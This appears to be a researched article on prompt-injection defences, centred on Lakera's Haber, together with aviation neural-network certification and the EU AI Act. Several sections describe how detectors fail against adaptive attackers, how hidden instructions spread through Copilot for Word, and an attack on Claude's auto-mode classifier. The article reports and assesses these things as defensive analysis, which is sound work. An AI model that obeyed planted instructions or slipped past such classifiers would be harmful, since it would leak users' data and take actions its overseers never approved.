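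Even if the figures are accurate, an application with a million legitimate requests a day would wrongly block up to 5,000 of them at a false positive rate of 0.5%, or 1,600 at 0.16%. If it also received 1,000 attacks a day, a filter with 98% detection and a 0.5% false positive rate would block 980 attacks and 5,000 legitimate requests, so about five in six blocked requests would be legitimate.

Attackers care about the 2% that gets through. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 50 passes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

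Real attempts are not independent. The 98% is an average over many different attacks, and a filter that blocks a prompt once will probably block it again. Someone who submits 50 rewordings of a familiar trick may fail every time, but someone who learns from each refusal may succeed in far fewer attempts. An attacker can reuse a wording that works, perhaps against other customers of the same detector. The formula also covers only the filter, and the model behind it may still refuse.

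### Independent tests

At the University of Edinburgh, Palit and Woods tested seven security tools for their paper *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025). They wrote or generated 500 prompts, about three-quarters of them malicious, for four imagined applications: a translator, a personal-finance assistant, a database tool and a general chatbot. They ran each prompt once alone and once with the application's system prompt before it. They also used a public collection of prompts from the company deepset.

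Lakera Guard performed best overall, but it detected only half of the attacks without the system prompts and 71% with them. Its false-positive rates of 5.7% and 14% are imprecise, because there were only 121 harmless prompts, some of which resembled attacks. With system prompts included, Lakera Guard caught every attack from Garak but missed 83% of those from another generator, PromptMap. Each group was small, but the gap suggests that Dropbox's choice of Garak could have favoured the product.

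*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a larger and more recent comparison linked to the French AI safety centre CeSIA, tested 33 systems from 17 developers. Some were specialised detectors like Lakera Guard, and others were general models, such as GPT-5.4, instructed to act as judges. None of the researchers works for a guardrail vendor. The table shows their results for Lakera Guard's default policy beside the earlier figures.

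| Source | Test material | Attacks detected | Harmless requests flagged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point | Not stated | Above 98% | Below 0.5% | Under 50 ms |
| Lakera | PINT, for detection | 97.7% | 0.16% | Under 17 ms |
| Palit and Woods | Own prompts alone | 50% | 5.7% | 66 ms |
| Palit and Woods | Own prompts with system prompts | 71% | 14% | 305 ms |
| Palit and Woods | deepset collection | 71% | 0.7% | 51 ms |
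| Waibl and colleagues | Two prompt-injection collections | 95.6% | 14.4% | 210 ms |
| Waibl and colleagues | Four jailbreak collections | 95.3% | 81.9% | 210 ms |

The 81.9% depends heavily on what counts as harmless. Waibl and colleagues put harmless requests inside jailbreak wording and counted them as harmless. The detector reacts to the wording, which Lakera's Gandalf paper calls the trigger, while the benchmark scores the request inside it, the payload. A bank might be glad to block a customer who asks for opening hours while telling the chatbot to forget its rules, but a creative-writing service would lose customers if it did the same.

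The prompt-injection result is a fairer test of Lakera's claims. Lakera Guard detected more attacks than any other system, but PIGuard, another specialised detector, caught 92.1% with 0.3% false positives, which most companies would probably prefer. In each independent test, Lakera Guard had either few false positives or a detection rate above 95%, but not both. These results don't directly refute the company's figures, since the product changed between the tests, customers can adjust its sensitivity and the delays may include network time. But buyers should not expect 98% detection with 0.5% false positives without testing the product on their own traffic.

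Haber told Goldman that using ChatGPT to secure ChatGPT was a "terrible idea". The benchmark results give this mixed support. No general model detected more than 69.2% of prompt injections, although the researchers had asked these models to look for harm, not injection. General models did better overall on jailbreaks. GPT-5.2, for example, detected 90.5% with 15.9% false positives. Haber worried that one trick could fool both the model and its guard. The benchmark doesn't test this, because it leaves out attacks tailored to a particular model. It also leaves out long conversations, agents and real traffic.

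### A filter or a boundary

The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", is the best-known critic of guardrail products. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he objects that vendors boast of catching 95% of attacks when, in web security, 95% is "very much a failing grade". A parameterised query stops SQL injection whatever the visitor types, but a filter blocks each attack only with some probability, so an attacker can keep trying until something gets through.

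Willison would rather limit what the system can do. His "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way of sending information out. An agent with all three can leak secrets, and removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft even if the attacker completely controls the model.

He also recommends a 2025 paper by Luca Beurer-Kellner and thirteen colleagues on design patterns for agents. Its principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In one pattern, the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything. If asked to send today's schedule to the boss, it commits to reading the calendar and emailing the result only to the boss's address. A malicious calendar invitation could still corrupt the text of the email, but it couldn't change the recipient or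 delete an appointment. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, goes further by having one model write a small program for the task, so that software can track where untrusted data goes.

These designs make agents less useful. An assistant that fixes its plan in advance can't read an email and then decide what to do about it, which is much of what people want from an assistant. Willison acknowledges that the patterns also can't help users who connect tools from different suppliers themselves. The two camps overlap, since Václav Volhejn, one of three lead authors on Lakera's Gandalf paper, also co-wrote the design-patterns paper.

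Published defences hold up poorly against attackers who adapt to them, according to research that Willison covered in his series *Prompt injection* in November 2025. Lakera responds by combining several defences and cutting off users who repeatedly trigger them, which helped when it replayed Gandalf attacks. Combining defences doesn't answer Willison's objection, because several imperfect filters still don't make a security boundary. Haber told Podjarny that no company or individual could solve AI security and that Lakera didn't claim to, which is more modest than Check Point's later talk of "end-to-end AI security".

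The better argument for a filter is that many useful products need all three parts of the trifecta. A company that builds one should limit the product's permissions first, then use a filter to reduce the remaining risk. Haber's advice on access rights already supported this approach, and in a March 2026 announcement from Check Point he said that the challenge included "what AI can do" as well as what it says. He and Willison now differ mainly on how much to rely on the filter.

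### Have the model makers fixed it?

Since Haber made his forecast about model providers in 2023, they have made their models much harder to attack. Willison tracks the evidence on his blog, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (2026). In June 2026 he described a public challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by emailing an AI assistant, and all of them failed. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a few lines of instructions listing what it must never do in response to an email. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which reports on the model's testing, has a short section on training against injection. In July, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet", citing the model's system card.

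Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code, its programming agent, on 72 scenarios with instructions hidden in outside material. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. But repeated attempts at the same scenario add little information. If the sample is counted as 72 scenarios, zero successes is still compatible with a true attack success rate of about 4%.

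Those models were running in "auto mode", in which a classifier allows or blocks the agent's actions, so the result doesn't show that the models can resist these attacks alone. It supports Haber's idea of a check outside the model but not his expectation about who would supply it, since Anthropic builds both the models and the classifier. In a separate study of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command that the researchers had slipped into the session. Anthropic says auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous actions. That is a strong case against relying on human approval, but the other 11% would have gone through.

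Other researchers soon found gaps. In August, Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode with Opus 5 that he said worked 80% of the time. One reader objected, and Willison agreed, that this wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense because the model never obeyed planted instructions. The attacker still gained control through material the agent had downloaded. A month earlier, Håkon Måløy had shown that hidden instructions could copy themselves from one document to another through Microsoft's Copilot for Word, a small-scale version of the spread between agents that Haber had predicted. Microsoft had 144 days' notice, but no fix covers the whole class of attack.

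Haber was right that providers would not fix everything. He also expected most progress to happen close to the application, but providers themselves have made much of the progress against hidden instructions. Willison finds their results impressive but would still not deploy a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

### From start-up to Check Point

This progress threatens the business Haber built. Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, told Mirko Zorz in *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (2026) that standalone prompt-injection detection was "on borrowed time" and that gateways and the model providers' own guardrails would absorb it.

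By then Check Point had already agreed to buy Lakera. It announced the agreement on 16 September 2025 without giving a price. Calcalist's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* reported an estimate of $300 million. It also reported that Lakera had about 70 employees and that Check Point had chosen it after evaluating more than 20 start-ups. Lakera had raised $20 million in July 2024 in a round led by the venture-capital firm Atomico, which brought its total funding to $30 million. Citi Ventures and Dropbox Ventures also took part in the round, and Citi and Dropbox were both customers.

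In its annual results, Check Point (2026) said it had completed the purchase in the last quarter of 2025 for about $190 million in net cash, which is lower than the earlier figure. The $190 million may leave out shares or later payments to staff, so the two figures could be compatible.

Check Point said that Lakera would form the foundation of a global centre for AI security, and Calcalist reported that the centre would be in Zurich. Lakera Guard became Check Point AI Agent Security, and its companion for red teaming, Lakera Red, became Check Point AI Red Teaming. Both names were still in the website's product menu in November 2026, when the company published Check Point's *What 70 European CISOs Told Us About Securing AI* (2026).

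In March 2026, Check Point combined Lakera's technology with that of Cyata, a company it had bought to find and control AI agents, in a broader product called the AI Defense Plane. Besides screening text, the product locates the agents in a business, maps the data and tools they can reach and governs their permissions. Haber, presenting it as Check Point's vice-president for AI security, argued that organisations need "more than model safety". He still has a commercial reason to say so, but the product now covers more of what his critics had asked for. It also fits Care's prediction that the products that last will be those that decide, as an agent runs, what it may do and on whose behalf.

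## From certifying aircraft software to the EU AI Act

Haber formed many of his views on safety at Daedalean, where he led the machine-learning team. The Zurich start-up set out in 2016 to build an autopilot that could replace a human pilot. In the interview Snyk published, Haber said he had helped build the company behind the first fully autonomous autopilot for aviation. Daedalean itself claimed only "crucial early capabilities on a path to certification" in a press release carried in Airscope's *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020).

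Haber told Podjarny that a neural network might be 96% or 97% accurate, which may be pretty good for a network, while aviation demands a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. The accuracy figure is a share of images, and the failure rate is per flight hour and applies to catastrophic failures, the kind that could destroy the aircraft.

Suppose a camera takes 10 pictures a second and a network looks for the runway in each one. At an error rate of 3%, the network gets about 1,080 of 36,000 pictures wrong every hour. Better training might halve that number, but it won't bring the rate close to one dangerous error in a billion hours. The system around the network therefore has to stop wrong answers from causing accidents.

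One way is to compare each picture with the ones before it and ignore a runway that jumps sideways for a tenth of a second. Suppose the aircraft is in danger only when nine pictures in a row are wrong. If the errors were independent, this would happen about 36,000 × 0.03⁹ times an hour, or 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target with less than a second of video. But low sun that hides the runway in one picture will hide it in the next too, so the engineers also need protection that doesn't fail for the same reason, such as a second instrument or a way to hand control back to the pilot. Haber values such fallbacks. When Podjarny asked whether an error page would count as a safety failure, Haber said it might be a healthy response.

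### Learning assurance

In July 2019, Daedalean and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began a ten-month study of how neural networks could be used in safety-critical aircraft systems. Haber led the work for Daedalean and Guillaume Soudain led it for EASA. They published a 104-page extract of their report in March 2020. Two months later, Haber gave a talk on the subject, summarised in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *“Certifying Neural Networks for Autonomous Flight,” a Presentation from Daedalean AI* (2020). He asked how a developer can test rare cases when the possible inputs are infinite, and how to convince a regulator that a model will withstand adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to fool it. He faced both questions again when he turned to language models.

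Regulators normally approve aircraft software through a process called development assurance. Engineers write down what the system must do, divide that into requirements for each part, and test the parts and then the whole system against the requirements. They draw the process as a V, with design down the left side and testing up the right. The process works because engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement. Nobody can do this for the millions of numbers inside a neural network, because training sets them from data.

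The 2020 report proposed learning assurance, which adds evidence about the data and the training. The extra stages turn the V into a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, list the steps. For the runway camera, they would work roughly like this:

1. **Requirements.** The engineers specify what the network must do and under what conditions, such as finding a paved runway in daylight.
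2. **Data management.** They collect and label suitable images and divide them into separate sets for training, for choosing between models and for the final test.
3. **Learning process management.** Before training, they decide which network designs to try and how to measure success.
4. **Training.** They train the candidates and choose the best one.
5. **Learning process verification.** They run the chosen model on the final test images to estimate how it will perform on new ones and to find out where it fails.
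6. **Implementation.** They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the one they trained it on.
7. **Verification of the installed model.** They check its speed and memory use, and whether the conversion has made it less accurate.
8. **Independent data and learning verification.** They confirm that they used the data correctly throughout and that it covers the requirements.
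9. **Requirements verification.** They test the whole system against the original requirements.

Keeping steps 4 and 5 separate is important because if the engineers ran many models on the final test images and kept the one that scored best, its score would partly reflect luck.

The resulting guarantees apply only within stated operating conditions, and Haber bases his definition of safety on this idea. Under a 2024 concept paper from EASA, the developer lists everything that could affect the network, including brightness, contrast and blur from a vibrating camera, and sets a range for each, which may depend on another range. The limits can be tighter than the aircraft's own, so a plane might be allowed to fly in weather in which the crew can't use the network. The training data has to represent the whole permitted range, and the developer has to know where it came from and protect it from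 corruption.

Learning assurance also needs a bound on generalisation, which is how well the network performs on inputs it hasn't seen. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a simple one. If a network gets a share ê of n test images wrong, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error rate e satisfies

e ≤ ê + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 100,000 test images and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.5 percentage points. If the measured error rate is 3%, the developer can be 99% confident that the true error rate is below 3.5%. More test images would narrow the margin without improving the network.

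The formula assumes that the test images are independent samples from the same distribution as the images captured in flight. Cima and colleagues say that performance on unseen data can't be guaranteed unless the distributions match, so they want the system to monitor its inputs for unfamiliar ones.

Mathematical proof offers stronger guarantees but has so far worked only for small networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes Reluplex, a program that proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

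Daedalean said in its press release that the 2020 analysis showed it was feasible to guarantee safety for neural networks at the appropriate levels. In its announcement, EASA called the report a first major step and noted that it relied on certain assumptions and a specific use case, a system for guiding landings by camera. Haber also cautioned that "more work is required to bring neural networks to full certification".

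### Where certification stands

The partners' second project ran from July 2020 to May 2021, and its report does not list Haber as an author. The project covered how to run a network on aircraft hardware, explain its outputs and include it in a safety assessment. The example this time was a camera system that spots other aircraft. EASA (2021) said it had used findings from both projects in its first draft guidance on machine learning.

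The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also worked with Daedalean and, according to the company, published a 140-page report in 2022 after flight tests of the landing system. According to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), the study examined whether the system could serve as a backup when GPS fails and whether the W-shaped process could meet the FAA's aims for future certification policy. The backup role is an example of narrowing a network's job so that less depends on it.

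The European rules are still unfinished. EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025, and the comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had yet to respond to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual parts of aviation. ED-324, the industry standard for certifying aviation AI, is also late. EUROCAE (2026), the European body for aviation equipment standards, lists it as under development, and its *WG-114* page gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

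Aviation rules for language models are further behind. The guidance EASA (2026) released for comment in June extends to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human present. But the regulations proposed in November leave generative AI for a later stage, according to Unmanned Airspace. Haber's work at Daedalean helped shape how Europe assesses neural networks in aircraft, but aviation has no finished method that he could have applied to chatbots.

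### Haber's case for regulation

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Soon afterwards, Haber complained in *Why We Need Concrete Use Cases for Successful AI Regulation* that the debate had split between people who thought Europe was already over-regulating and people who wanted new rules immediately. He called regulation "fundamentally a good thing", citing safe tap water, medicines and aircraft. He thought good rules could give Europe an advantage, provided start-ups could still innovate.

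He drew three recommendations from his work with regulators in aviation and health care. Start-ups, AI experts and regulators should work together closely enough for each to learn the others' language. Regulators should rely on principles, with concrete suggestions for meeting them, instead of trying to write exhaustive rules. Most importantly, both sides should test general proposals on real use cases and turn what they learn into guidance.

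EASA's later guidance follows much of this advice. It sets objectives, suggests ways of meeting them and applies them to examples, including the landing system from the 2020 project. But the 2024 concept paper is 283 pages long, which suggests that even principles need a lot of detail once a regulator has to check that companies meet them. Working through use cases is also slow, since the rules are still in draft seven years after the first project began. Haber's essay doesn't address the risk that companies supplying the use cases will gain influence over the rules they have to follow.

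He predicted that traditionally regulated sectors would not adopt the Act as it stood, because it had to "fit in" with their existing rules. He was right about aviation. EASA (2026) explains that Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law. The agency's November 2025 proposal is meant to translate the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation rules.

### Generative AI and the claim to have advised the EU

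By January 2024, Haber was running Lakera and the EU had reached political agreement on the Act. In *I advised the EU on its landmark AI Act*, published in Fortune, Haber (2024) wrote that generative AI had nearly undone the Act. Officials had spent years discussing narrower systems, such as those used for medical diagnosis or credit scoring. When language models became popular in late 2022, they had to choose between keeping the narrow law and extending it, and he thought they did a bit of both. He said the Act had been in motion for more than four years by then. The Commission published its proposal only in April 2021, so he must have been counting the preparatory work.

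Haber wrote that generative AI, where he expected the most economic activity, had entered the Act through a "comparatively small addendum". The chapter on general-purpose AI models is short, at six of the Act's 113 articles, but his description understates how much of the Act applies to generative AI. A company that uses a language model to rank job applicants, for example, also has to follow the rules for high-risk systems, which officials drafted before ChatGPT existed.

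The article calls Haber "an advisor to the EU" who witnessed debates behind closed doors. It mentions conversations in Brussels but doesn't name the institution he advised or describe his role. In his 2021 essay, Haber claims less, saying that "we" had a chance to speak with the team that created the proposal. His biography on The Org doesn't mention an EU advisory role, though it is short and could easily have omitted one. His work with EASA is much better documented, because the press release names him as Daedalean's project leader. But that project was about aircraft and ended a year before the Commission proposed the Act.

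### The forecast and the timetable

Haber also wrote that the Act would "be enforced within the next 12-24 months", which meant between January 2025 and January 2026. Lakera repeated the forecast on its website, next to an offer to connect companies with its regulatory experts. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages.

| Rules | Start date | Months after Haber's article |
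|---|---|---|
| First eight bans, including social scoring | February 2025 | 13 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 19 |
| Enforcement of those duties by the Commission's AI Office | August 2026 | 31 |
| Ninth ban, on AI that generates sexual images without consent or child abuse material | December 2026 | 35 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 47 (originally 31) |
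| High-risk systems built into products | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 55 (originally 43) |

The two later dates for high-risk systems come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act. Euronews (2025) reported the Commission's plan for a delay in November 2025. The final law came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026), less than a week before the rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply. The Omnibus did not move the AI Office's enforcement date (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026).

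Haber's forecast was right for the first bans and the initial duties of model providers, but wrong for the high-risk rules, which affect many of the companies he was addressing. The forecast looks better if counted from the Act's entry into force, because the original date for stand-alone systems was exactly 24 months later. He couldn't reasonably have foreseen the Omnibus, but a company that followed his advice to move quickly would have prepared for the high-risk rules years early.

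The reason for the delay also supports the warning in his article that much of the technical fine print was still to come and would determine what the law meant in practice. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one purpose of the postponement was to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the high-risk rules took effect.

### Article 15 and prompt injection

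Article 15 is the part of the Act closest to Haber's work at Lakera. It requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, which developers can do with backups and fail-safe plans, as aircraft engineers do.

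For cybersecurity, a high-risk system must resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection, but its wording seems broad enough to cover such attacks. An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV is an outsider using a specially designed input to alter the system's output. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as high-risk, so such a recruitment tool would have to meet Article 15.

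An office assistant with access to email probably wouldn't count as high-risk, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose. Answering ordinary email isn't a high-risk purpose, however many inboxes the assistant can read or messages it can delete. According to Haber, that level of integration makes a successful injection so damaging. The article of the Act that best describes the threat may therefore not cover some of the applications that worry him most.

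Article 15 also doesn't specify how many attacks a system must resist, who should carry them out or whether the attackers may adapt. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply this detail, and a developer who follows one is legally presumed to comply. Guidance from OWASP and the NCSC is more specific about prompt injection and a company can use it today, but following it doesn't create that legal presumption.

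### What carries over to language models

The main objection to applying aviation methods to language models is that deliberate attackers break the generalisation bound's assumption that inputs come from the distribution the developer tested. Attackers study a network to find its weaknesses and choose their inputs accordingly, whereas conditions such as fog arise independently of the network.

Open-ended language makes this worse because sentences, unlike brightness, have no measurable range. LLM applications are also easier for attackers to reach, since anyone can send an email but few people can place a misleading object in front of an aircraft's camera at the right moment.

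Haber proposes narrowing the application until its developer knows what input to expect. The Gandalf trial gives this some support. Players found narrower applications harder to break on average, though they still broke them.

Limits on what the application can do are more dependable because the developer can test them without predicting the attacker's words. They are also closer to the approach of aircraft engineers, who deal with a network that is 97% accurate by adding parts that don't share its weaknesses.
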